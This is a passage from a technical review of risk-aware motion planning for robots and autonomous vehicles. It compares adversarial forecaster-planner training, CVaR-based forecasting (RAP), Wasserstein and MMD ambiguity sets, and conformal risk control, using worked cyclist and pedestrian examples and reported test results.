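The second line keeps the forecast plausible. The forecaster may move probability towards dangerous behaviour, but the KL divergence between its forecast and real behaviour must stay within a limit δ, which the designer sets. Without this limit, the forecaster could predict that every pedestrian will run straight at the robot.

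### Why use regret instead of cost?

A simpler adversary would raise the planner's cost c(r, ĥ) and ignore the demonstrator. In the cyclist example, with no KL limit, this adversary can predict with certainty that the cyclist will veer. The planner's best response is then to stay behind the cyclist, as in worst-case planning.

Now suppose the demonstrator moves aside and the adversary tries to raise regret. Subtracting the demonstrator's cost from each entry in the cost table gives the following regrets, where q is the forecast probability of a veer.

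| Plan | Regret if he stays in lane | Regret if he veers | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course | −1 | 80 | 81q − 1 |
| Move aside | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay behind | 9 | −10 | 9 − 19q |

The adversary now does badly if it predicts a certain veer, because the planner would stay behind and do better than the demonstrator by 10, or if it predicts no veer, because the planner would keep course and do better by 1. The adversary's best result is zero, which it gets with any q from 1/81 to 9/19. In that range the planner's best reply is to move aside, which is also the only choice that keeps its regret at or below zero whatever the adversary predicts.

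Regret also makes the KL limit easier to set. If cyclists really veer in one encounter in a thousand, raising the forecast to 1/81 takes a KL divergence of

(1/81) · ln((1/81) / 0.001) + (80/81) · ln((80/81) / 0.999) ≈ 0.020 nats

Raising it to 9/19 takes about 2.6 nats. If the adversary raises cost, the designer has to choose a limit δ between these two values, because the car keeps its course under a smaller limit and gets stuck behind the cyclist under a larger one. If the adversary raises regret, the car moves aside under any limit above 0.020 nats.

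An adversarial forecaster that is not constrained by the demonstrator's behaviour can make a planner drive worse. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, Zhao and Soatto (2025) steered a forecaster so that the nearest road user's predicted path moved towards whatever plan the car was considering. In simulated encounters with a jaywalker, a planner that used only these forecasts scored 62.1 out of 100 for its driving, compared with 79.6 when it used ordinary forecasts. Constant caution was a poor policy because the car had to slow down for pedestrians who ran but pass ahead of those who walked slowly.

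The cost used as a reference also matters. In an earlier game, *Robust Forecasting for Robotic Control* (Agarwal, Fridovich-Keil and Chinchali, 2022) compares the controller's cost with what it would have been had the controller known the true future. The forecaster is trained to help the controller, while a separate adversary distorts the recorded movements that the forecaster receives as input. The paper reports that a forecaster trained this way performed about 30% better than the baselines on lane changes unlike those in training.

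Perfect foresight is a harder standard than a human driver. With foresight, the car in the cyclist example would keep course when the cyclist stays in his lane and drop back when he veers, at costs of 0 and 10. An adversary maximizing regret against this standard sets q to 9/19, where moving aside and staying behind are equally good for the planner. The planner's safest policy is then to stay behind in 9 out of 19 encounters, whereas it never needs to stay behind when the reference is the human demonstrator.

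However, the demonstrator's judgement limits the result. If the true veer probability is 0.001 and the table's costs are right, moving aside has an expected cost of 1.019, compared with 0.1 for keeping course. A planner trained on a demonstrator who moves aside will copy this unnecessary caution. If the demonstrator keeps course instead, the planner can guarantee zero regret by doing the same, so the training adds no protection.

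### One round of training

Kedia and colleagues begin with a maximum-likelihood forecaster and a nominal planner, both neural networks, and then repeat three steps:

1. The current forecaster predicts a future ĥ for each recorded situation, and the current planner produces a plan r.
2. The planner takes a gradient step, which means a small change to its weights that lowers its loss on those predictions.
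3. The forecaster takes a gradient step on its own loss.

After a fixed number of rounds, training stops and returns the latest version of each network. The two losses are

planner loss = average of [c(r, ĥ) − c(d, ĥ)]

forecaster loss = average of [c(d, ĥ) − c(r, ĥ) − λ · log Q(h | x)]

The demonstrator's cost c(d, ĥ) doesn't depend on r, so it has no effect on the gradient of the planner's loss. The planner just learns to lower its own cost under the current forecasts.

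The demonstrator's cost affects the forecaster, which lowers its loss by predicting people where they would obstruct the planner's path but not the demonstrator's. For example, if the planner passes closer to a cyclist than the demonstrator did, the forecaster shifts the cyclist's predicted position into the space that only the planner uses. When the two paths are the same, their costs cancel and this effect disappears.

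The last term, weighted by λ, replaces the KL limit. It penalises the forecaster for assigning low probability to the recorded behaviour. A smaller λ gives the forecaster more freedom to depart from an ordinary forecast and predict danger.

Kedia and colleagues apply the method to pedestrians by treating each person in a scene as the robot in turn. The network produces a forecast and a plan for everyone, and the planner may also receive information that the forecaster lacks, such as where that person is going. The cost depends on the gap g between the robot and another person at each time step, and on a safety margin m:

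- if they overlap (g is negative), the cost is −g + m/2
- if the gap is smaller than the margin, the cost is (g − m)² / 2m
- if the gap is larger than the margin, the cost is zero

With a margin of half a metre, for example, the penalty is 0.04 for a gap of 30 centimetres, 0.25 for touching, and 0.35 for an overlap of 10 centimetres. The total is the sum over all time steps. If several people are nearby, only the one with the highest penalty counts.

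### What the performance guarantee requires

Kedia and colleagues argue that if training brings the game to within ε of an equilibrium, the planner's average cost against real behaviour will be at most ε above the demonstrator's. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone.)

The argument comes from *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), which studied how machines learn by imitating demonstrations. In the paper's game, an opponent picks, from a fixed class, the reward function under which the learner falls furthest short of the demonstrator. If the true reward function is in the class, the learner's real shortfall can't be larger than the one the opponent found. When the learner can practise in the environment, the total shortfall is at most 2Tε for a solution within ε of equilibrium and rewards between −1 and 1 at each of T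 steps.

Forecasts take the place of reward functions in the forecaster-planner game, and the argument becomes

true regret ≤ highest regret under any allowed forecast ≤ ε

The left-hand inequality assumes that real behaviour is among the allowed forecasts. The right-hand inequality assumes that the planner can imitate the demonstrator, which makes a highest regret of zero possible, and that the training method brings the highest regret within ε of zero. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for neural networks.

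Any limit δ allows real behaviour as a forecast, because its KL divergence from itself is zero, but the forecaster must also be able to represent it. The forecasters in the experiments predict one trajectory per person with a single bell-shaped spread around it, so they can't represent 2% of cyclists swerving while 98% hold their line.

**The guarantee assumes that the planner can imitate the demonstrator.** A driver may move aside because a cyclist glanced over his shoulder, but the planner's input may not include the glance. Recordings of pedestrians also omit where each person was going. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) explains that a learner that can't observe the context can't solve such a game directly, because it can't evaluate the payoff. If the planner's best achievable regret is v instead of zero, the guarantee weakens from ε to v + ε.

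A planner that produces only one path also has difficulty when demonstrators solve the same problem in different ways. Swamy and colleagues give the example of an expert who flies a simulated drone past trees, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner that copied the average of the expert's actions flew straight into a tree. With a loss that rewarded swerving in either direction, the learner got through the forest.

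**Training finds a near-equilibrium.** The proof relies on *no-regret* learning, in which a method's average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. This regret is different from the planner's regret against the demonstrator.

In one version of the proof, the opponent finds its best reply to the learner's policy in every round, while the learner updates by a no-regret method. Imitating the demonstrator would have given a payoff of zero in every round, so the learner's average payoff is at most slightly above zero. At least one round is as good as the average, and the learner keeps the policy from the best round. In another standard result, both players use no-regret methods, but the guarantee applies to the average of their strategies over all rounds.

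Kedia and colleagues return the networks from the last round, which neither result covers. In the cyclist example, the last round can be far from equilibrium. Suppose veers make up 0.1% of the recordings, λ is 10, and each player moves all the way to its best reply. When the car keeps course, the forecaster's best reply is to predict a veer with about 88% probability. The car's best reply is then to stay behind. The forecaster lowers the probability to about 0.03%, and the car goes back to keeping course. The cycle repeats without the car ever moving aside. Small gradient steps reduce these swings, but the result can still depend on when training stops.

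The no-regret argument also depends on the game being *bilinear*, a property that Kedia and colleagues cite. The expected cost is a sum over pairs of plans and futures, where each term is the probability of the plan times the probability of the future times the cost of the pair. It is therefore linear in the planner's probabilities when the forecaster's are fixed, and vice versa. But training changes the weights of neural networks, and the probabilities are not linear in those weights, so the usual guarantee for gradient steps no longer applies.

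Agarwal and colleagues are more cautious about their own game, claiming at best a *local* equilibrium because they use neural networks. Neither player can improve on a local equilibrium with a small change, though a large one might help. Ordinary gradient methods may fail to find even a local equilibrium. A more elaborate method would find one if one exists, but they judged it too slow, so they used a standard optimiser and checked whether the result met the mathematical conditions for a local equilibrium.

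A local equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee than the one Kedia and colleagues need. It limits the planner's regret only under forecasts close to the one the forecaster already learned. The plan could still perform badly if other agents behaved dangerously in a very different way.

### Two directions of KL divergence

In Kedia and colleagues' formulas, the limit in the definition of the game and the penalty in the forecaster's loss use KL divergence in opposite directions. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the limit and the penalty differ. Kedia and colleagues don't discuss this difference.

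The limit applies to KL(Q ‖ P), which averages over what the forecaster predicts and is infinite if the forecaster gives any probability to behaviour that never occurs under P. The penalty instead averages −log Q(h | x) over the recorded behaviour. With the recordings standing in for P, this equals KL(P ‖ Q) plus a constant that the forecaster can't change. The penalty becomes infinite when the forecaster gives no probability to something in the recordings.

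| Veers in the recordings | Veers in the forecast | KL(Q ‖ P), the stated limit | KL(P ‖ Q), the penalty used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1/81 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| 0.1% | 9/19 | 2.6 | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 6.9 | infinite |
| None | 1/81 | infinite | 0.012 |

The bottom row shows the case that motivates the method. If the recordings contain no veers and the designer uses them as P, the forecaster can never predict a veer under the stated limit. If the true probability of a veer were even 2%, the true distribution would lie outside the allowed set and the performance guarantee would fail. With the penalty, the forecaster can add the veer for a penalty of only 0.012 nats. The penalty therefore suits the method's purpose better than the limit that Kedia and colleagues state.

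One weakness of the penalty is that it doesn't measure how strange the added behaviour is. The penalty is 0.012 nats whether the forecaster gives 1/81 of the probability to a sudden swerve or to a cyclist jumping sideways over the car, because both take the same amount of probability away from the recorded behaviour. Something else must rule out the impossible futures. In the pedestrian tests, the network partly does this, since Kedia and colleagues based it on Trajectron++, a forecaster designed to produce physically feasible movement.

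The form of the forecast also affects how the penalty works. A forecaster with one bell-shaped spread can shift the whole predicted path or widen the spread, but it can't add a small chance of a swerve. If the spread stays the same, the penalty increases with the square of the distance from the average recorded path, so a 30-centimetre shift incurs nine times the penalty of a 10-centimetre one. This keeps the predicted path near the recorded ones, but the forecaster then predicts a cyclist who rides slightly closer to the car every time, rather than one who occasionally swerves.

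### Forecasts and demonstrations drawn separately

The guarantee has another gap, also visible in the equations. Kedia and colleagues want to compare the planner with the demonstrator in real encounters, where the demonstrator's plan and the other person's movement occurred together. In the game, however, the forecaster draws ĥ based only on the situation x, and the loss pairs it with the recorded plan d, so any coordination between the demonstrator and the other person is lost.

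Suppose a demonstrator and a pedestrian meet in a corridor. In half of the recordings, the pedestrian passes by the wall and the demonstrator by the window. In the other half, they swap sides. They never collide, so if a collision has a cost of 100, the demonstrator's real average cost is zero.

When the forecaster draws the pedestrian's side independently of the demonstrator's, the two end up on the same side half the time, and the demonstrator appears to have an average cost of 50. A planner that picks a side at random also has an average cost of 50, whatever the forecaster predicts, so it appears to match the demonstrator and has zero regret in the game. Against the recorded pedestrians, however, it would collide in half of the encounters, and its true regret would be 50. The guarantee fails even if the forecaster has the probabilities exactly right.

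The error is smaller when the situation x already shows who will take which side. It is likely to be largest in dense crowds, where people work this out with each other at the last moment. The fixed-path forecasts that made robots freeze in crowds also left out this kind of coordination.

The formulas also give the planner the forecast future ĥ as an input. This causes trouble if ĥ is a single draw, because the planner is then told which future it will face. In the cyclist example, it can keep course if the cyclist is forecast to stay in his lane, and stay behind him if he is forecast to veer. Its average cost is then 10q, lower than the demonstrator's 1 + 19q for every q. The forecaster's best option is therefore to predict no veer at all, and the car never learns to move aside. The regret table above assumes instead that the planner is given only the probability and must commit to one plan.

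A single forecast can still train the planner to be cautious if there are more than two possible futures. The cyclist could stay in his lane, veer fully into the car's path, or drift left by any amount in between. Moving aside may be the best response to some amount of drift, and training the forecaster to raise regret favours predicting that amount. This may be closer to what happened in the experiments, where the forecasts were single trajectories.

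### Tests with simulated and recorded pedestrians

Kedia and colleagues tested the method in CrowdNav, a simulator in which a robot moves through a group of people. In their tests, five simulated people ignored the robot. They collected 5,000 demonstration episodes from another program, which was trained by reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward for avoiding collisions and reaching the goal. They used half the episodes for training and half for testing. The networks received two seconds of past movement and planned the next two.

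They also used ETH-UCY, a collection of five datasets of real pedestrians. They trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each dataset had been the test set. Here the networks received 3.2 seconds of movement and predicted the next 4.8.

The adversarial forecaster predicted more dangerous behaviour. Plans had a much higher collision cost against its forecasts than against ordinary forecasts or the recorded futures, and some of the nominal planner's paths collided with the predicted people. In CrowdNav, the planner trained against the adversarial forecaster had lower collision costs and fewer collisions than the nominal planner under both kinds of forecast. It also had a lower collision cost against the recorded futures. Kedia and colleagues present these results in charts and don't state the size of the reductions. The error ranges were larger on ETH-UCY, which they attribute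 to noisy measurements and the variety of real behaviour.

Displacement errors rose slightly, as one would expect from networks that no longer aim only to match the recordings.

| Network | CrowdNav ADE | CrowdNav FDE | ETH-UCY ADE | ETH-UCY FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-likelihood forecaster | 0.268 | 0.371 | 0.387 | 0.947 |
| Adversarial forecaster | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.950 |
| Nominal planner | 0.184 | 0.268 | 0.387 | 0.947 |
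| Planner trained against the adversary | 0.193 | 0.283 | 0.391 | 0.956 |

The planner's ADE rose by about 5% in CrowdNav and 1% on ETH-UCY, so the new plans stayed close to the demonstrations on average. They may still have changed a lot in a few scenes.

The comparison doesn't show that the adversary caused the lower collision cost. In these tests, Kedia and colleagues trained the nominal planner only to reproduce recorded movement, not to minimise expected cost, and they introduced the collision cost in training together with the adversary. Some of the improvement may come from training a planner to avoid collisions, regardless of the adversary. A third planner, trained on the same collision cost with ordinary forecasts, would separate the two effects.

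The cost function also leaves out delay. Any plan that keeps everyone beyond the safety margin has zero cost, even if the robot stands still. In the cyclist example, staying behind would then have zero cost, so no forecast could give that plan a positive regret, and the comparison with the demonstrator would no longer discourage excessive caution. The small displacement errors suggest that the planner didn't become very cautious, perhaps because it started as an imitator. But the results can't show how much the extra safety delayed the robot.

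These were also open-loop tests, which compare plans with recorded movement without carrying them out. This is less of a problem for CrowdNav, because its simulated people move the same way whatever the robot does. Real pedestrians react, so when a plan collides with a recorded person in ETH-UCY, that person might have stepped aside if a robot had carried out the plan.

A moving robot's early mistakes also affect the situations it faces later. Swamy and colleagues show that when a learner trains only on recorded situations, the upper bound on its shortfall grows with the square of the number of steps, because an early mistake can take it somewhere the demonstrator never went. With an ε of 0.01 and 100 steps, a learner that practises in the environment has a shortfall of at most 2. The bound for a learner trained only on recordings is 200, which is uninformative because the shortfall can never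 exceed 200 anyway.

The tests include no independent set of rare dangerous events. The planner did better against ordinary recorded behaviour and against hazards from the forecaster it had trained with, but it is unknown whether it would cope with a pedestrian who suddenly turns around. Kedia and colleagues propose future work on forecasts that can represent several possible futures and on closed-loop tests with sudden changes of goal.

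### Later work

Kedia and Choudhury's group later worked on robot arms that operate alongside people. In *ManiCast* (Kedia, Dan and colleagues, 2023), the forecaster learns to predict how a person's movement will affect the cost of the robot's plan, especially when the person switches from one movement to another and ordinary forecasts have large errors. This addresses the mismatch between likelihood and planning cost without exaggerating the danger. The group ran the system on a real robot arm, which stirred a pot while making way for a person's hand, took part in handovers and helped to set a table.

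Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) present a more recent game for automated driving in *World Models as Adversaries*. They call updating both players at the same time "notoriously unstable" when both are large neural networks, so they first train the adversary against a fixed planner, then freeze it while the planner learns to respond. This gives the planner a steady opponent, but the frozen adversary can't learn to exploit weaknesses that the planner develops later. They also measure regret against an earlier version of the planner, so they don't need a human demonstration of how to respond to each attack.

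## How can a forecast be made pessimistic by a set amount?

In the game between forecaster and planner, how pessimistic the forecasts are depends on a penalty weight, the demonstrations and when training stops. A designer may prefer to set the pessimism directly, with a number that has the same meaning in every scene. A common choice is the risk level σ of *conditional value at risk* (CVaR).

### The average over the worst outcomes

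CVaR at risk level σ is the average cost over the worst fraction 1 − σ of outcomes. At σ = 0 it equals the expected cost, and as σ approaches 1 it approaches the highest possible cost.

Suppose cyclists veer in one encounter in a thousand and the car keeps its course. At σ = 0.95, the worst 5% of encounters consist of all the veers, which make up 0.1%, and another 4.9% in which nothing happens. The average cost over this 5% is

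(0.1 · 100 + 4.9 · 0) / 5 = 2

A nominal planner would arrive at the same figure if it believed that cyclists veer in 2% of encounters. Averaging over the worst 5% means ignoring the other 95% and dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.05, so every outcome in that tail becomes 20 times as likely. CVaR is therefore an expected cost under a distorted forecast. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives this *dual form* for a finite list of outcomes. In the notation used here, it is

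CVaR = max over Q: Σ Q(h) · c(r, h)

subject to: 0 ≤ Q(h) ≤ P(h) / (1 − σ), and the Q(h) add up to 1

P is the ordinary forecast, and Q is an adversary's forecast, which can assign any outcome at most 1/(1 − σ) times its probability under P.

*On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) proves that the two descriptions agree. The proof starts from a third way of writing CVaR, with a threshold cost t:

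CVaR = min over t: t + (average of max(0, c − t) under P) / (1 − σ)

For any forecast Q that the adversary may use and any t, the expected cost under Q is t plus the average of c − t under Q. Replacing c − t with max(0, c − t) cannot lower this figure, and neither can then replacing each Q(h) with its upper limit P(h)/(1 − σ). The result is the expression that the formula minimises, so no permitted forecast can have an expected cost above CVaR. The adversary reaches CVaR by giving the highest-cost outcome its maximum probability, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

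Choosing a risk level therefore amounts to choosing an adversary. The table shows the effect for a veer probability of 0.001.

| σ | Largest multiplier | Distorted veer probability | CVaR of keeping course | CVaR of moving aside | CVaR of staying behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.02 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1% | 1 | 1.19 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2% | 2 | 1.38 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 2.9 | 10 |
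| 0.998 | 500 | 50% | 50 | 10.5 | 10 |

The planner changes its action when the distorted probability passes one of the two break-even values. It moves aside once σ reaches about 0.919 and stays behind once σ reaches about 0.998.

The veer is the worst outcome for both ways of passing, so the adversary distorts the forecast in the same way for each. In general, though, the distortion depends on the plan. For example, the car's speed may determine whether the worst case is a pedestrian walking slowly or quickly.

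### One risk level for rare and common behaviour

A fixed σ has a drawback that does not appear in the table, which covers only one veer probability. At σ = 0.95, the car moves aside once veers are more common than about 1 in 1,620, which is sensible if the designer distrusts small probabilities. But it also stays behind once they are more common than 2.4%, although expected cost would justify that only from 47%. The adversary can make any behaviour with a forecast probability of at least 5% certain.

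A limit on KL divergence restricts changes to the probability of common behaviour more tightly than CVaR does. A limit of 0.020 nats lets an adversary raise a probability of 0.1% to about 1.2%, but 50% only to 60%. A CVaR adversary that can raise 0.1% to 1.2% can also raise 50% to 100%. The KL limit is a better fit for a designer who mainly distrusts the forecast's small probabilities.

### Moving the pessimism into the forecaster

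A planner can minimise CVaR with an ordinary forecaster, but it has to estimate the tail from a limited number of draws. With 16 draws at σ = 0.95, the worst 5% is less than one draw. Nishimura and colleagues avoid this in RAP by training the forecaster to produce the distorted distribution itself. A nominal planner can then average the costs of a few draws to get a value that should be close to CVaR. The planner's algorithm doesn't have to change, which matters to a company that already uses a complicated planner.

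The training works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary forecaster. RAP uses a conditional variational autoencoder, which draws a short list of random numbers, called the *latent variable*, from a bell curve that depends on the situation. A decoder turns these numbers and the person's past movement into a future path. Different draws give different futures, such as a slow walk or a fast one. After this step the forecaster's weights stay fixed.
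2. Add a second encoder. From the past movement, the risk level σ and the robot's planned path, it computes a different bell curve for the latent variable.
3. Draw many futures from the ordinary curve, compute their costs for the robot's plan, and estimate the CVaR. Call this r.
4. Draw futures from the second encoder's curve and average their costs. Call this r̂.
5. Adjust the second encoder to reduce the loss α · ρ(r̂ − r) + β · KL(biased curve ‖ ordinary curve).

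The weights α and β set the balance between the two terms, and α grows during training. The function ρ penalises underestimates of the risk in proportion to their size, but large overestimates only logarithmically, so the forecaster tends to overestimate the danger. Because training uses random values of σ, the user can choose the level of pessimism afterwards.

More than one forecast can match a given average cost. If the car keeps its course, the average cost is 2 whether the forecast has 2% veers or has every cyclist drifting just far enough to give a cost of 2. The KL term favours the forecast closest to the ordinary one. However, it compares the two bell curves for the latent variable, not the predicted paths, so a small change in the curve could still change the paths a lot.

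RAP does the heavy sampling during training instead of on the road. For the larger of their two models, Nishimura and colleagues trained the ordinary forecaster in a little over six hours. Training the second encoder on the same graphics processor took four days and ten hours, because each estimate of CVaR needed 64 draws at first and 256 later.

### What RAP achieved in tests

Nishimura and colleagues tested RAP, the CVaR planner and a nominal planner in their road-crossing simulation with slower pedestrians. They measured a collision-time cost, which is high when the robot and the pedestrian are close to colliding. Each figure is an average over 500 episodes, and the risk-averse rows use σ = 0.95.

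| Forecaster | Planner minimises | Draws | Pedestrians | Collision-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Expected cost | 64 | As in training | 0.23 |
| Ordinary | Expected cost | 64 | 25% slower | 0.44 |
| Ordinary | CVaR | 64 | 25% slower | 0.37 |
| RAP | Expected cost | 64 | 25% slower | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | CVaR | 1 | 25% slower | 0.46 |
| RAP | Expected cost | 1 | 25% slower | 0.34 |

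With a single draw, the worst 5% and the average are the same number, so the CVaR planner was no longer risk-averse. RAP did as well with one draw as with 64. When both methods had 64 draws, their results differed only slightly (0.34 against 0.37, each with a margin of 0.02). RAP's main benefit is therefore that it needs fewer draws. None of the planners matched the 0.23 that the nominal planner had with familiar pedestrians.

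The test also suited the method because the slow walk was already the dangerous one in the training scene, so biasing the forecaster towards slow walks also prepared the planner for people who walked even more slowly. A hazard that the ordinary forecaster had never learned to predict would be a harder test. The planner also drew its predictions for a starting plan and improved the plan against them, without updating them for the plan it finally chose.

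Nishimura and colleagues then applied RAP to recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in scenes where two road users interact, and this time measured only the forecasts. At σ = 0.95, the final displacement error of the best of 16 draws rose from 3.8 to 10.1, while the error of a single draw rose only from 13.1 to 15.3. Individual draws were not much further from the truth, but they bunched around the dangerous path and rarely included what really happened. Displacement error is a poor score for a pessimistic forecaster because it penalises this intended behaviour.

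On average, the cost of the biased forecasts was within 0.03 of the CVaR estimate for every σ up to 0.95, but it was 0.22 below the estimate at σ = 1. The robot's recorded plan would have revealed part of the answer, so the second encoder received only the robot car's past movement and had to predict where the car would go. In one failure, the robot car did not go straight ahead, but the other vehicle's predicted path would have been dangerous if it had.

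Nishimura and colleagues warn that RAP may still underestimate risk when σ is close to 1 and may be inadequate for extremely unlikely catastrophes. They attribute this to the difficulty of solving the training problem exactly. Sampling probably also contributes, because the training target r is estimated from draws. A one-in-a-thousand veer appears in only 23% of batches of 256 draws, and a one-in-100,000 veer in about 0.3%.

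### Behaviour missing from the forecast

If the ordinary forecast gives the veer a probability of zero, as a forecast based on counts would after 200 encounters without one, no risk level below 1 helps, because any multiple of zero is still zero. The limit on KL(Q ‖ P) in the forecaster-planner game has the same weakness. A neural forecaster rarely gives exactly zero, but if it gives the veer a probability of one in a billion, multiplying that by 20 makes no practical difference.

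The forecasts that an adversary may choose from form an *ambiguity set*, and *distributionally robust* planning means choosing the plan that does best against the worst forecast in the set. To protect against missing behaviour, the set has to allow probability to move to new places. A popular way to do this is to limit the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into another:

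W(P, Q) = min over all ways of matching P to Q: average of ‖x − y‖

Here x is an outcome under P and y is the outcome matched to it under Q.

Suppose none of the 200 recorded cyclists swerved. A forecast in which 2% swerve by 1.5 metres moves 2% of the probability by 1.5 metres, so its distance from the recorded data is 0.02 · 1.5 = 0.03 metres. An ambiguity set with a radius of 0.03 metres therefore includes this forecast, even though no such swerve was recorded.

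The worst forecast in such a set is easy to find. Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, sort the sampled outcomes by their distance from a collision and move the nearest ones into collision first, until the radius is used up. If every recorded cyclist was a distance d from a collision, the worst collision probability is the radius divided by d. With a radius of 3 centimetres, that gives 2% at a distance of 1.5 metres and 1% at 3 metres. Leaving more room therefore lowers the planner's worst-case collision probability, even though no recorded cyclist veered.

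Distance is a crude guide to plausibility, though. The same average shift of 3 centimetres would also allow one cyclist in a thousand to jump 30 metres sideways. Designers need a separate rule, such as a limit on acceleration, to exclude impossible movements.

| Limit on the adversary | Can it add a veer that the forecast excludes? | What determines how much of the limit a veer uses |
|---|---|---|
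| CVaR, multiplier at most 1/(1 − σ) | No | – |
| KL(Q ‖ P) at most δ | No | – |
| KL(P ‖ Q) at most δ | Yes | Its probability |
| Wasserstein distance at most ε | Yes | Its probability times its distance |

The third row corresponds to the penalty in the forecaster-planner game.

### How large should the ambiguity set be?

A guarantee holds only if the true distribution lies inside the set. According to Gracia and colleagues, the earlier sampling-based planners they know of that use Wasserstein sets all treat the radius as a setting to tune. None of them computes a radius large enough for the set to contain the true distribution.

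*Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026) computes the radius from data. It divides the space of outcomes into cells, counts the samples in each, and uses each count to work out the lowest and highest plausible probability for that cell. The radius is the largest Wasserstein distance that these limits allow. For an empty cell, the calculation resembles the rule of three. With 200 encounters, no veers, and just two cells, "in lane" and "veer", the upper limit for the veer cell is 2.2% at 95% confidence overall. Moving 2.2% of the probability by 1.5 metres gives a radius of about 3 centimetres, ignoring the width of the cells.

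The number of samples needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions in the outcomes. Gracia and colleagues used 100 million samples in an experiment with a four-dimensional system. They reduce the number needed by learning separate sets for lower-dimensional quantities such as position. Their planner guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the probability of avoiding obstacles exceeds a chosen level at every time step. It assumes that the robot's movement follows linear equations, or equations that feedback control can make linear. Figueiredo and colleagues extend the approach to nonlinear movement. In both papers the uncertainty comes from disturbances to the robot's own motion, which are easier to sample repeatedly under the same conditions than people's behaviour is.

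*Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information* (Rahaman, Kumari and Hota, 2025) describes a planner for driving among other vehicles. Its ambiguity set is centred on a forecast that depends on the car's own plan, so the planner can account for other drivers' reactions. The set contains every distribution within a given *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) of that forecast. MMD compares two distributions by the averages they give to a family of smooth functions. Like a set based on Wasserstein distance, this set can include behaviour that the forecast excludes. The planner requires the CVaR of the car's shortfall from a safe distance to be zero or less under every distribution in the set.

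Rahaman, Kumari and Hota learned the forecasts from simulated vehicles that tried to avoid the car. They tested the planner against cooperative vehicles, vehicles that ignored the car, and hostile vehicles that changed speed by twice as much as the car did. They ran each scenario 25 times. With a planner that assumed constant velocity, the closest approach stayed around the safety limit. The robust planner kept more distance but needed much more computing time, and both increased with the radius of the set. The tests did not measure how much the extra distance delayed the car.

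For N independent samples, the true distribution lies within the following distance of the sampled one with probability at least 1 − δ:

√(C/N) + √(2C · log(1/δ)/N)

The constant C is 1 for the kind of functions used here, so two distributions can be at most √2, or about 1.41, apart. The paper illustrates its forecasts with sets of eight data points. Eight independent samples and 95% confidence give a radius of 1.22, which would admit almost any behaviour. Reducing the radius to 0.1 would take about 1,200 samples. Rahaman, Kumari and Hota call the formula conservative and estimate a smaller radius by resampling the data. The formula covers only the error from having few samples, so it does not guarantee that the set will still contain the true distribution when drivers who used to cooperate become hostile.

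### Setting the margin from past forecast errors

*Conformal prediction* measures how wrong a forecaster has been on examples held back from training and adds a margin of that size to every new forecast. It does this without describing the distribution.

Suppose the designer records the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions in each of 200 held-back encounters. For 95% coverage, the margin is the 191st smallest of these errors. If the new encounter is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that all orderings of the 201 are equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any of the 201 ranks. The probability that it falls within the margin is therefore at least 191/201, or just over 95%. The planner adds this margin to the distance it keeps from every predicted position.

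The guarantee holds even if the forecaster is poor, although the margin will be wide. If there are too few data for the chosen coverage, the method returns an infinite margin. For example, 99.9% coverage needs at least 999 encounters, so with 200 the margin is infinite.

But the guarantee is an average over all encounters. If cyclists veer in 2% of them, a margin with 95% coverage may miss every veer, because coverage depends only on how often the forecast fails, regardless of how much harm follows.

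*Conformal risk control* extends the method to harm. The designer defines a loss that shrinks as the margin λ grows and cannot exceed some maximum B. The method then picks the smallest margin for which

(sum of the n recorded losses at margin λ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ the permitted average loss

This amounts to assuming that the next encounter will be as bad as possible. For a car that keeps its course after 200 encounters without a veer, the left-hand side is 100/201, or about 0.5, whereas a simple average of the record is zero.

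The permitted loss is still an ordinary average. Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, replace it with CVaR and related risk measures. At a risk level of 0.9, each loss in the worst tenth of those recorded gets a weight of 10, and the others get zero. The imagined worst encounter also gets a weight of 10. They use a separate set of examples to estimate the threshold where the worst tenth begins, though their proof takes that threshold as known.

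In the first simulation, a car had to avoid stationary obstacles with a radius of 2 metres. The planner's location estimates were off by 1 metre in each direction on average, and it had no information about this error. With 1,000 calibration examples, the method added a margin of 2.25 metres for CVaR and 2.36 metres for the Wang risk measure.

Both margins are larger than the obstacles' radius, mostly because the location estimates are bad. A rough calculation from the stated error distributions gives a true CVaR of about 2.2 metres for the location error, so the calibration added only a few centimetres. If the planner knew about the offset in the estimates and corrected it, a margin of about 1.1 metres would be enough. Conformal methods measure the size of a forecaster's errors and widen the margin equally in all directions, even when the errors all point the same way.

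The second simulation had a moving obstacle and a forecaster that was off by half a metre in each direction. Over 1,000 runs, Eom and Ersal compared their planner with one that estimated CVaR from 100 draws of the faulty forecast.

| Result | CVaR from forecast draws | CVaR with conformal margin |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the risk limit at least once | 52.9% | 6.0% |
| Runs that avoided the obstacle | 67.5% | 100% |
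| Average planning time | 104.9 ms | 49.9 ms |

The first planner was nominally just as risk-averse, but it collided in about a third of the runs because it computed CVaR from a wrong forecast and so misjudged the risk. The planner with the conformal margin still collided in 6% of runs. This does not contradict the guarantee, which holds on average over all obstacle paths, not for each path separately.

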